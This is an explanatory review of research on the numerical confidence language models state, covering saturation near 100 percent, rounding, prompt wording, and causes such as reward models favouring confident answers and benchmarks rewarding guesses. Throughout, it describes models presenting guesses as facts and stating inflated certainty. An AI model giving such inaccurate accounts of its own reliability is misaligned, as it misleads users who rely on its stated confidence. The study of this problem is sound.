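Without token probabilities, researchers can still use stated confidence and sampled confidence. Stated confidence costs almost nothing extra. Sampling gets expensive near 100 percent, because showing that a model gives an answer at least 99.9 percent of the time takes about 3,000 unanimous replies to one question. Testing calibration at that level takes about 3,000 such questions, or nine million replies. Even modest sampling can cost too much in a cascade. Zellinger and Thomson note that about 15 replies from Llama 3.1 8B cost as much as one from the 405B model, so asking the larger model once would probably be better.

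For short, direct answers, some interfaces allow a method that needs fewer samples. OpenAI's reference page describes a setting called logit bias, which adds a chosen number to a token's score before the model samples. Suppose a model answers A with a probability of 99.9 percent and B otherwise, so the log-odds of A are 6.9. Adding 6.9 to B's score makes the two answers equally likely. If each then appears in about half of 100 replies, the original log-odds were between about 6.5 and 7.3, so the probability of A was between about 99.85 and 99.93 percent.

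This could also separate answers that a service reports as exactly 1, if their scores still differ. It works only if the model accepts the setting, and OpenAI warns that support for such settings varies between models, particularly newer reasoning models. It also doesn't help when the model writes out its reasoning, because the bias would apply to every token of that reasoning.

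## How strongly do stated confidences cluster between 90 and 100 percent?

When a user simply asks for a percentage, small open models state a confidence of 95 percent or more for about nine in ten answers. Leading models from late 2026 vary far more. On the same test, Claude Opus 5.5 stated a confidence of 90 percent or more for 2 percent of its answers, while Gemini 3 Flash did so for 89 percent. The type of question and the wording of the request also strongly affect how high the stated confidences are.

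In an early and much-cited paper, *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Vicuna and LLaMA 2 to answer eight sets of questions, ranging from arithmetic to law, and to state their confidence in each answer. Most of the stated confidences were between 80 and 100 percent and were multiples of five, which resembles the way people talk about confidence.

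A model can have a good calibration score even when all its stated confidences are identical, as GPT-4 did on grade-school mathematics. With a plain prompt, its ECE was 0.31 and its AUROC was 0.81. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, accuracy rose to 93.6 percent and GPT-4 stated 100 percent confidence in every answer. The ECE fell to 0.064, but the AUROC must have fallen to 0.5, because identical confidences cannot separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

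### Small models at the ceiling

*Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026) provides the most detailed measurement. In this preregistered study, seven models with 3 to 9 billion parameters answered 524 trivia questions and stated their confidence as a percentage after each answer. The models always output their most probable token, so the replies involved no random sampling.

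On average, 91.7 percent of the stated confidences were 95 percent or higher. This share ranged from 72.4 to 96.8 percent across individual models, and six of the seven were above 87 percent. Two models never stated a confidence below 50 percent in more than 500 answers. The models answered only 59 to 76 percent of the questions correctly. Discrimination ranged from 0.53 to 0.68, so the few lower confidences gave some indication of which answers were wrong.

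Cacioli argues that this is a failure of validity and not only of calibration. In psychological testing, a score is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Suppose a model states 99 percent for answers that are right 80 percent of the time, and 95 percent for answers that are right 60 percent of the time. Its calibration is poor, but a user can correct for that by reading 99 as 80 and 95 as 60. If the model states 95 percent for both groups, the user can't tell them apart by converting the stated confidence. The same problem arises when a service reports token probabilities as exactly 1.

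When a model gives most of its answers the same top confidence, a few lower values can add little information. If a model is 70 percent accurate and gives 91.7 percent of its answers the top value, then in the best case the other 8.3 percent are all wrong. The top value still covers all the right answers and 21.7 of every 30 wrong ones, so by a rough calculation the AUROC can't exceed 0.64.

A conversion could do slightly better than this with real models, because Cacioli's ceiling includes 95, 98 and 100 percent, which it could still separate. The study's formal test is also cruder than the argument behind it. It only distinguishes confidences above and below 50 percent, and it rejects a model if nearly all its answers, or nearly all its wrong answers, fall in the upper half. A model that stated 60 percent for doubtful answers and 99 percent for safe ones would fail, although its confidence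 would be very useful. The raw distributions are therefore better evidence than the "invalid" verdict that all seven models received.

A model that states nearly the same confidence for every answer can still contain information about which answers are wrong. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) tested Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, on 1,000 trivia questions. The model's stated confidence was at the ceiling for 97.7 percent of answers and had an AUROC of 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. The spread of its first-token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.70, and a simple classifier applied to its internal state reached 0.81.

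Larger models may cluster less. Cacioli cites a 2026 study by Kumaran and colleagues that found graded confidence values in Gemma 3 27B, a much larger member of the same family. The two Gemma results come from separate studies, so size may not be the only difference.

*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) had four open models state their confidence at each step of their reasoning. At the first wrong step, average confidence was 95.3 percent for Qwen2.5-7B, 97.6 for Llama-3.1-8B, 99.3 for Mistral-7B and 99.9 for Phi-4. Phi-4 was the largest of the four, with 14.7 billion parameters, but its average comes from only 25 problems.

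### Leading models in late 2026

In *EarthRecord*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) report the distributions of stated confidence for twelve recent models. The models worked as agents, writing and running code to analyze decades of satellite data and answer 226 questions about forests, lakes, cities and fires. Each model tried every question three times and gave a confidence between 0 and 1. The next table covers the runs in which a model answered instead of declining for lack of evidence.

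| Model | Share of answers at 90% or more | Share below 70% | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.1% | 0.1% | 0.67 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 54.6% | 4.3% | 0.79 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 52.4% | 2.9% | 0.70 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 45.4% | 5.6% | 0.78 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 41.3% | 11.2% | 0.76 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 36.5% | 11.7% | 0.85 |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 36.4% | 9.3% | 0.63 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 20.6% | 35.6% | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 9.7% | 23.3% | 0.75 |
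| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4.8% | 44.3% | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.9% | 37.4% | 0.79 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.7% | 66.1% | 0.70 |

Only Gemini 3 Flash came close to the small models in how often it stated confidences near the top of the scale. The three Claude models hardly used that range, and Opus 5.5 was too cautious. It was right in 89 percent of its runs, the best result of the twelve models, but its average confidence was only 72 percent even on the answers it got right.

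Models that rarely stated very high confidence did not always give more useful confidence ratings. Claude Haiku 5.5 almost never stated confidence above 90 percent, while GPT-6.1 Terra did so for more than a third of its answers, yet Terra's confidence was better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The share of answers above 90 percent may be too high for some OpenAI models because they often declined the harder questions. GPT-6 Astra declined in 39 percent of its runs on questions about what was on the ground, and it might have stated lower confidence if it had answered.

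Other tests of recent models give quite different distributions. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked models 41 questions about invented financial documents, three times each. Given only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol stated confidences between 90 and 100 percent for all 123 answers, averaging 98.5. Claude Fable 5 did so for 97 of its 123.

Fable 5's stated confidences clustered much lower in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), where models had to work out an author's age from written answers. They averaged 67.7 percent, with a standard deviation of only 7 points. DeepSeek V4's averaged 88.0 percent, with a standard deviation of 5.2 points. Confidences that are all near 88 percent are nearly as hard to use as those all near 100. In that study, a stated confidence was a far better indicator of which model gave it than of whether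 the answer was right.

Stated confidences can also cluster below 90 percent. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), models from seven providers scored texts on subjects such as climate risk and gave a confidence with each score. About 30 percent of the confidences were exactly 0.80, and more than four-fifths were between 0.70 and 0.95.

Some of this variation probably depends on whether a question looks hard. Michael and colleagues had eleven models guess a person's age at death from their sex and current minimum age, and state the chance that the guess was within a given number of years. The average stated confidence was 80.5 percent with a margin of 20 years and 34.2 percent with a margin of one year. The second figure is far below 100 percent, though still far above the true chance of 9.6 percent. A narrow margin is an obvious sign of difficulty that trivia questions lack.

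Explaining the confidence scale to models may also reduce clustering. ffrench-Constant and colleagues included questions that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Their prompt told models that 25 percent meant a random guess among four options. Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole scale, and its answers were more often right when its stated confidence was higher. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the worst calibrated of the 15 models, almost always gave values near 25 percent or between 80 and 100 percent.

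### Rounding to multiples of five

Michael and colleagues used the same questions about age at death to measure rounding. Multiples of five made up 91.4 percent of the confidences stated by chat models, which answer without a separate reasoning stage, and 61.1 percent of those stated by reasoning models.

These averages hide large differences within each group. Among the models the study counts as chat models, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two others always gave multiples of five, but Gemini 2.5 Flash did so only 48.9 percent of the time. Among the reasoning models, the share was 98.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 18.0 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without rounding, about a fifth of stated confidences would be multiples of five, so Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no sign of rounding.

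Rounding matters most at the top of the scale. A model that uses only multiples of five can state only 90, 95 or 100 percent in this range. If its true chance of being right is 98 percent, the nearest values it can state imply an error rate of either 5 percent or zero. It also can't express the difference between 99 and 99.9 percent. Token probabilities don't have this problem. In the three models for which Michael and colleagues had both stated confidences and token probabilities, fewer than 1 percent of the token probabilities were multiples of five.

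### Changing the request

Researchers have tried several ways of asking models for their confidence, which often changes the answers but doesn't always improve them. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) gave five small models questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. They then asked for a confidence as either a decimal or a percentage, with 0.8 and 75 percent as the respective examples.

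With the decimal wording, average stated confidence ranged from roughly 83 to 98 percent across models, while accuracy ranged from 16 to 29 percent. The models were evidently not just copying the example. Switching to percentages changed the gap between confidence and accuracy by less than three points for Gemma, Mistral and Qwen, and raised it from 61 to 70 points for Phi-4-mini. For Llama-3.2-3B the gap fell from 60 to 32 points, but the 32-point figure comes from only one version of the prompt, because the others produced too many replies without a readable number.

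Missing numbers can distort a histogram of stated confidence, because it includes only the replies that contain a usable number, and these may not be typical. On a set of film reviews, Mistral-7B gave a readable decimal in only 0.2 percent of its replies to one version of the prompt, but in at least 94 percent of its replies to each of three other versions with the same confidence question.

Even when a model's average stated confidence stays high, asking for confidence in a different format can change how its answers rank. Ghosh and colleagues asked small Qwen2.5 models for their confidence in three formats, one of which was a whole number from 0 to 100. They had decided in advance to count a correlation of at least 0.60 between formats as evidence of a stable underlying quantity. All the correlations were well below 0.60, and one was −0.07.

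A coarser scale doesn't necessarily spread out stated confidences. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) reports that Qwen3-32B still used only a few values on a scale from 0 to 9.

Models are sometimes less overconfident when they express confidence in words rather than numbers. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested a model in situations where it should have been uncertain. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14 percent of cases when it answered in words, 27 percent when it had the option to abstain, and 80 percent when it had to choose a number, with 5 meaning "certain".

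Cacioli also tried expressing confidence in words, with ten categories from "No chance" to "Almost certain", but this failed for a different reason. Accuracy fell below 5 percent in five of the seven models, perhaps because the prompt asked them to classify the likelihood that "the answer above" was correct without ever asking for an answer. The confidence values moved away from the ceiling, but they are of no use when the model never properly gave an answer.

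In *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023), larger models were able to express their confidence in words. The study had GPT-4 choose from a list of phrases and converted each phrase into a probability using a survey of 123 people. The phrases had a lower calibration error than a single numerical confidence on two of three question sets. Numerical confidences had the lower error on all three when the model first had to list four possible answers and give a probability for each.

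### When stated confidence was the better signal

Tian and colleagues asked for several answers as part of a broader comparison, whose main result seems to conflict with the evidence of saturation. They found that for the preference-trained models of 2023, stated confidence was often better calibrated than the probability the model assigned to its answer. Most companies did not reveal token probabilities, so the researchers estimated this probability by sampling ten answers to each question. The next table gives the calibration errors for two of the models.

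| Model | Questions | Sampled confidence | Stated confidence, one answer | Stated confidence, four answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | TriviaQA | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.054 |
| GPT-3.5 | SciQ (science) | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.065 |
| GPT-3.5 | TruthfulQA | 0.451 | 0.389 | 0.203 |
| GPT-4 | TriviaQA | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| GPT-4 | SciQ (science) | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| GPT-4 | TruthfulQA | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 |

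Stated confidence had lower error than sampling in every row except for Claude 1, whose stated confidence for a single answer did worse on SciQ and TruthfulQA.

Asking for four answers helped most on the harder question sets. Tian and colleagues compare this method to a known remedy for overconfidence in people, who become less sure of an answer after considering alternatives. The four probabilities should also add up to no more than 1, which gives the model less room to default to 95 percent. Xiong and colleagues found a similar benefit for GPT-3.5. Asking for several guesses gave an average ECE of 0.178 on five question sets, compared with 0.250 for step-by-step reasoning with one answer, and raised the average AUROC from 0.56 to 0.65.

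The results of Tian and colleagues are compatible with saturation because they compare two flawed signals, stated confidence and confidence estimated by sampling. Preference training tends to concentrate a model's probability on one answer, so ten samples often agree. Suppose a model is right 70 percent of the time and all ten samples agree on every question. Its sampled confidence is then always 100 percent, which gives a calibration error of 30 points. If the model always writes "90%", the error is only 20 points, but its stated confidence is no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

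The measures of discrimination support this reading. For GPT-4 on TriviaQA, stated confidence cut the calibration error by more than two-thirds, but it was slightly worse than sampling at identifying the answers most likely to be right. The comparison also can't show which signal is better at very high confidence, because with ten samples the only possible values at the top of the scale are 90 and 100 percent.

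The advantage of stated confidence doesn't extend to small models on hard questions. Karmakar and Chatterjee read token probabilities directly from five models and found that, on MMLU-Pro, stated confidence had an ECE 29 to 58 points higher than token probabilities in all five. On four easier question sets, the difference was usually close to zero or favored stated confidence. Small models stated high confidence on MMLU-Pro even when their token probabilities were spread over several options.

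## What makes a model state high confidence?

Post-training makes open models state much higher confidence. The best-tested explanation is that reward models score an answer higher when it comes with high stated confidence. In small models, researchers have also found components that raise stated confidence, and have lowered it by altering those components. Two other common explanations, that models imitate confident human writing and that tests reward guessing, have only indirect support.

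### Imitation of human writing

Xiong and colleagues suggested that models copy the way people write about certainty. A base model learns to write "95%" the way it learns any other text, so it could pick up people's preference for round numbers and their tendency to give a percentage mainly when they feel sure.

Imitation does not seem to be the main cause, because base models only imitate text and those tested did not state very high confidence. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, asked the base versions of Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B how confident they were of answering a question correctly. Their averages on four question sets were between 45 and 67 percent, while the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen and Llama averaged about 88 percent. Another experiment in the same paper gives base Llama averages of only 19 to 24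 percent, so the base figures are unstable, but none is close to 90 percent.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, provide similar evidence from six open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They showed each model every answer option for a set of MMLU questions, one at a time, and asked for the chance that it was correct. One option in four is right, so a calibrated model's confidence would average 25 percent. The ECE averaged 0.39 for the base models and 0.61 for the instruction-tuned versions in their usual chat format. The gap between average confidence and accuracy can't exceed the ECE, so average stated confidence was at most 64 percent for the base models and at most 86 percent for the tuned versions.

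Ordinary human text is therefore unlikely to be the main source of the clustering of stated confidence near 100 percent. Imitation may still contribute during supervised fine-tuning, because the example replies may seldom express doubt. Researchers could test this directly by varying the share of hedged replies in the fine-tuning data and measuring how stated confidence changes.

### Reward models that prefer high confidence

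*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared two models before and after preference training. One was a version of Llama 3 8B trained with RLHF, and the other was Tulu 2 7B, trained with DPO. Both answered multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. The ratings were spread over much of the scale before preference training, but most were near the top afterward.

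To find out why, the researchers tested reward models on RewardBench, a set of prompts, each with a better and a worse response. They made two copies of the same response and added a random confidence number from 7 to 10 to one and from 0 to 3 to the other. The reward models consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher, even when the response was the worse of its pair. They also picked the worse response over the better one much more often when the worse response had a high confidence number and the better one had a low number than when neither had a number.

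A biased reward model might have little effect on the model it trains, so Leng and colleagues also ran RLHF themselves, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard RLHF algorithm. In some runs, a quarter of the single-turn prompts asked the model to state its confidence as well as its answer. They then tried two ways of removing the bias.

The first, PPO-M, gives the reward model further training on responses with confidence scores attached. If a is the better response and b the worse one, the loss is

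$$-\ln\sigma\bigl(R(a,\text{high})-R(a,\text{low})\bigr)-\ln\sigma\bigl(R(b,\text{low})-R(b,\text{high})\bigr)$$

This teaches the reward model to prefer high confidence on good responses and low confidence on bad ones.

The second, PPO-C, leaves the reward model unchanged but removes the confidence from a reply before scoring it. If the reply then scores r, the running average of recent scores is m, and the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1 is s, the model receives

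$$r+2(r-m)(s-0.5)$$

For a reply that scores one point above average, stating full confidence adds a point and stating zero confidence subtracts one. For a reply that scores one point below average, the effects reverse.

The next table shows results for Llama 3 8B on CommonsenseQA when it answered without reasoning first. The last column is the accuracy plus the ECE, which estimates the average stated confidence. This works if the model is overconfident in every bin, because its ECE then equals its average confidence minus its accuracy.

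| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 71.8% | 0.208 | 0.589 | 92.6% |
| PPO, ordinary prompts | 76.4% | 0.173 | 0.582 | 93.7% |
| PPO, some prompts ask for confidence | 77.5% | 0.222 | 0.511 | 99.7% |
| PPO-M | 77.1% | 0.121 | 0.557 | 89.1% |
| PPO-C | 77.0% | 0.046 | 0.584 | 81.6% |

The third and fourth rows give the cleanest comparison because those runs used the same prompts and differed only in the reward model. Replacing the biased reward model with the corrected one nearly halved the ECE, and lowered it on all six question sets when Llama answered directly. With the biased reward model, Llama got only 10.5 percent of the GSM8K mathematics problems right when it answered directly. Its ECE equaled its error rate and its AUROC was exactly 0.5, as would happen if it stated 10 out of 10 confidence on every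 problem.

Ordinary PPO had a much smaller effect, raising the implied confidence by about one point. The ECE fell because accuracy rose by more. Ordinary PPO lowered Llama's ECE in nine of twelve comparisons, although Leng and colleagues write that it degrades calibration. In these runs, most of the harm from the reward model's bias occurred when the training prompts included a request for a confidence.

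The two remedies mostly lowered stated confidence without making it more informative. Neither had a better AUROC on CommonsenseQA than the model that had only supervised fine-tuning. PPO-C also doesn't give the highest reward for stating 70 percent confidence when an answer has a 70 percent chance of being correct. Its reward is linear in the stated confidence s, so it is highest at full confidence when the expected score is above average and at zero confidence otherwise. A version of PPO-M for DPO did better, raising the AUROC of a DPO-trained Mistral-7B on all six question sets with direct answers and lowering the ECE on five.

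The source of the bias is less clear. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) attributes it to human annotators, who often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. But preference data seldom contain numerical confidence scores, so a reward model would have to extend a preference for a confident tone to a number such as "Confidence: 9". The bias is also separate from the sharpening of token probabilities under a KL penalty, which happens even if the reward model scores every answer correctly.

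### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that models present guesses as facts because most tests reward guessing. A typical test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess that has probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing scores better than abstaining whenever p is above zero. For example, a random guess at someone's birthday earns an average of 1/365 of a point.

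Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. Model A answers "I don't know" to the other 40, while model B guesses and gets four of them right. If each correct answer earns one point and errors carry no penalty, B wins 64 to 60. Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting points for wrong answers based on a confidence target. For a target of 75 percent, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or three points, per wrong answer. (Their text gives two points for this target, but their formula gives three.) B's score then falls to 64 − 108 = −44, while A's stays at 60.

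"Why Language Models Hallucinate" (Kalai et al., 2025) examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, grades responses on a scale from 1 to 10 and might give partial credit. The paper also describes asking DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. The model gave three different wrong dates.

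The argument better explains why a model answers at all than why it states a high percentage. A grader who checks only the date gives the same mark to "March 7, 5% sure" and "March 7, 99% sure", so this grading doesn't directly reward the higher number. It could still affect stated confidence indirectly if a model that always guesses learns to phrase guesses and known facts the same way.

There is some evidence that models phrase right and wrong answers alike. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) measured how often models hedged without being asked to. About three-quarters of the wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64 percent of the time and unhedged ones 40 percent, but hedging was a poor guide to errors, with an AUROC of 0.56. When questions left out information that the models needed, such as who or what the question was about, only 27 of 471 attempted answers first stated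 an assumption or pointed out the gap. These results fit the grading argument, but they would also fit a reward model that gives higher scores to a confident tone.

Santosh Vempala, who co-wrote the paper with Kalai and colleagues, called the work "entirely theoretical" in a talk about it. Testing it would require training otherwise identical models under the two scoring rules and comparing their stated confidence. Grading also can't be the whole explanation, because developers compete on many of the same benchmarks, yet their models stated very different levels of confidence on the same satellite-data questions.

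### Where the number forms inside a model

A language model processes text through a stack of layers and keeps an internal state, a long list of numbers, for each token. Researchers can change this state at one token and one layer and see how the output changes. This gives stronger evidence than a correlation because everything else in the calculation starts out the same.

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) used such changes to find out when a model forms a confidence rating. It might work out the rating only when the user asks, or it might produce the rating along with the answer and retrieve it later. The model's state at the line break right after the answer can distinguish these possibilities, because the request for a rating came later in their prompts and a model's state at one token can't depend on later text.

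In Gemma 3 27B, the rating was already forming at the line break. The team computed the average difference between the model's states after high-confidence and low-confidence answers. Adding this difference at the line break, a technique called steering, raised the rating, and subtracting it lowered the rating. The effect was strongest in layers 21 to 25. At the colon just before the rating, steering was most effective in later layers, 30 to 35, which suggests that the information moves from the line break to the colon. Steering one token after the line break had no effect.

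The team also copied the model's internal state at the line break from one question to another. Copying from a low-confidence question lowered the rating of a high-confidence answer, although the question and answer stayed the same. Copying between two questions with similar confidence had much less effect, so the state at the line break carried information about confidence as well as about the particular answer.

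These experiments show how the rating reaches the output, but they don't explain why it is too high. Gemma 3 27B used both ends of the scale in this study, and its AUROC was 0.71. After the researchers scrambled the answer, restoring the state at the line break recovered only part of the rating, so the model probably has other routes to the rating.

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of inflated confidence in two smaller models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Each model answered a factual question and then rated its confidence from 0 to 99. When the answer was wrong, the researchers replaced it in the conversation with the correct one and measured how much this shifted the model's preference between high and low ratings. For the cases where the replacement sharply lowered confidence, they estimated how much each connection inside the model contributed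 to the change.

Removing the 3,000 most important connections in each model, fewer than 0.6 percent of the total, eliminated 74 to 79 percent of the preference for high ratings on two of the three question sets. The components with the largest effects were mostly in the middle and late layers and were largely the same across all three sets.

Zhao and colleagues then steered the ten most important components away from high confidence and tested the models on all the questions, not only the selected cases. The table shows the best result from a range of steering strengths.

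| Model | Questions | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | PopQA (factual) | 0.492 | 0.111 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | PopQA | 0.570 | 0.020 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | MMLU | 0.281 | 0.188 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MMLU | 0.171 | 0.074 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | PopQA | 0.647 | 0.068 |

This is good evidence that the components drive the high ratings, but weaker evidence that steering makes the ratings more useful. For Llama on PopQA, increasing the steering strength from 0.5 to 0.6 lowered the ECE from 0.063 to 0.020 but raised the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.161. Steering doesn't change the answers, so the stronger setting probably made the ratings for right and wrong answers more alike. A simple formula fitted to the stated numbers also gave a lower ECE than steering in all four of the paper's comparisons.

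Zhao and colleagues used further replacements to rule out the possibility that inserting the truth lowered the rating because these components respond to errors. In one example, Qwen2.5-3B had answered "architect" when asked for Henry Feilden's occupation. The next table shows the replacements for that question and the average fall in the preference for high ratings across the cases tested.

| Replacement | Example | Average fall |
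|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | politician | 8.50 |
| Same answer in other words | political leader | 8.24 |
| Plausible wrong answer | priest | 7.71 |
| Unrelated phrase of similar length | board game | 8.68 |

A wrong answer lowered the rating almost as much as the right one did. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the components make the model confident in what it said, largely regardless of whether it is true.

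A simpler possible explanation is that the model chose "architect" because it gave that answer a high probability, so any replacement, including the correct answer, may have had a lower one. The researchers had also selected cases in which the correct answer lowered confidence. In other cases it raised confidence, and the top ten components behind the two effects did not overlap. Even these small models therefore have some ability to recognize a correct answer, but it works through different components from those that inflate the rating.

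### Confidence in the model's own answer

A chat model receives a conversation as messages labeled "user" or "assistant", with its own replies labeled "assistant". Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested whether the label affects confidence. They put the same answer to an MMLU question in either the assistant's message or the user's, and asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct. The table shows how many percentage points higher the confidence was when the answer was in the assistant's message. When confidence was given in words, the researchers converted seven phrases, from "very low" to "very high", into numbers.

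| Model | Stated as a percentage | Stated in words |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1 | 23.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 19.5 | 41.6 |
| Qwen3 30B | 35.4 | 46.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 12.1 | 27.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 32.1 | 19.8 |

All the differences are statistically significant, but they vary a lot between models. Model size doesn't explain the variation, because the percentage effect was smaller in the larger Llama model but greater in the larger Qwen and Gemma models.

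Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an "ownership bias", but the models had not produced most of these answers. The researchers placed each of the four options in the assistant's message in turn, including those the model would not have picked. They therefore varied whether an answer was attributed to the assistant or the user. The effect could come from excess trust in the assistant, distrust of the user, or both. Attributing the answer to a neutral third party would help separate these explanations.

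They recommend presenting a model's answer as the user's when asking for confidence, which improved calibration in every model. But three-quarters of the options in this test were wrong, so almost any drop in confidence would have improved the expected calibration error (ECE). For Qwen3 30B, moving the answer to the user's message lowered average confidence by 35.4 points and the ECE by 34.7, so nearly all the improvement came from the drop in confidence. When the model chooses its own answers, it gets 83 percent of these questions right, and a drop that large could easily make it underconfident in those answers.

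The chat format also has a smaller effect than the training that comes with it. Averaged over the six models, the ECE of stated percentages rose from 0.39 to 0.55 when the researchers replaced the base models with instruction-tuned ones but kept the plain prompt. Adding the chat format raised it to 0.61. In the experiments of Zhao and colleagues, all the replacement answers were in the assistant's message and still lowered the rating, so the assistant label isn't enough to produce high confidence.

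### Information that the stated number loses

A model's internal state often predicts whether an answer is right better than its stated confidence does, as Cacioli found for Gemma 3 4B. This held at all six combinations of layer and token in the study, so the model doesn't state high confidence simply because it lacks information about its errors.

Miao and Ungar offer a geometric explanation. They had a model answer each question 50 times and fitted a linear formula to predict the share of right answers from the model's internal state. For the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the predicted and actual shares had a correlation of 0.80. A second formula predicted the confidence the model would state. Each formula corresponds to a direction in the space of internal states, and the two directions were almost perpendicular (cosine similarity below 0.04), so a change in the signal for accuracy would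 have little effect on the signal for stated confidence.

Steering along the confidence direction greatly changed the confidence that models stated. In the base version of Mistral-7B, average confidence on competition mathematics ranged from 23 to 99 percent depending on the steering. The direction therefore affects the output, but the claim that it is separate from accuracy is less secure, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular. When Miao and Ungar computed the directions from group averages instead, the similarity between the confidence and accuracy directions reached +0.26 if the model only rated its confidence and −0.63 if it solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same reply. The relationship therefore depends on the prompt and on how the directions are measured.

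Models appear to act on some form of confidence, even though their stated confidence is a poor guide to errors. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on SimpleQA to four models: GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model and an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model. The models first had to choose an answer, and the researchers recorded their token probabilities and stated confidence. The researchers then asked the same questions again, with an extra option to decline.

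The models mostly declined questions on which their confidence had been low. Confidence predicted these refusals about ten times as strongly as alternatives such as the topic of the question or the availability of outside information about it. Stated confidence helped predict which questions a model would decline even after controlling for token probabilities, although it was worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. The model's internal state just before the answer contained more information than either signal.

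Researchers used steering to test whether confidence causally affects how often Gemma 3 27B declines to answer. Raising confidence made the model decline less often, and lowering it made the model decline more often. However, they built the steering direction from the gap between confidence in the best answer and confidence in declining, so it may include a tendency to decline as well as confidence that the answer is right. In their statistical analysis, a shift of confidence between the options accounted for most of the effect, but this doesn't fully separate the two.

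### How strong is the evidence for each cause?

| Proposed cause | Best available test | Type of evidence | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human text | Base models compared with tuned ones | Indirect, mostly against | 4–70 billion |
| Biased reward models | Same training with two reward models | Intervention | 8 billion |
| Grading that rewards guesses | None for stated percentages | Theoretical argument | — |
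| Particular internal components | Altering the components | Intervention | 3–7 billion |
| Assistant label on the answer | Same answer under two labels | Intervention | 4–70 billion |

Several of these causes could operate together. Reward models are a reason for training to raise stated confidence, and the internal components are how a trained model produces the high number. No experiment here connects the two. Zhao and colleagues studied only instruction-tuned models and suggest repeating the analysis on versions saved before and after each stage of training. That would show whether preference training creates the components they found or strengthens existing ones.

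The interventions most relevant to inflated confidence used models with at most 8 billion parameters, and none used a leading model from late 2026. Differences in reward models might help explain why current models from different developers state such different confidences on the same questions. Outsiders can't check this without access to the developers' reward models and to versions of each model from before preference training.

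## How often are models wrong when they are nearly certain?

The error rate at a stated confidence of 95 or 99 percent varies. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 95 percent confidence on a set of science questions and got 2 percent of them wrong. When five leading models of late 2025 predicted real events with more than 90 percent confidence, they were wrong 15 to 32 percent of the time. Measuring confidence by token probability or repeated sampling also fails to catch some errors, because the model gives the wrong answer a high probability and repeats it almost every time it is asked.

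### Errors behind an average of 99 percent

In the study by Michael and colleagues, eleven models stated an average confidence of 88 percent, which implies 12 errors per 100 answers, but they made 21. The paper charts the accuracy of claims made at exactly 100 percent confidence but doesn't give the figures. Some individual models had an average confidence so close to 100 percent that their results show roughly how accurate models are at that level.

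The next table shows Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on four question sets. The implied errors are the errors a calibrated model would make at the same average confidence.

| Questions | Answers | Average confidence | Implied errors | Actual errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT reading passages | 173 | 92.7% | 13 | 2 |
| SciQ (science) | 995 | 95.4% | 45 | 24 |
| LSAT logic puzzles | 86 | 98.0% | 2 | 3 |
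| BoolQ (yes-or-no trivia) | 2,503 | 99.35% | 16 | 378 |

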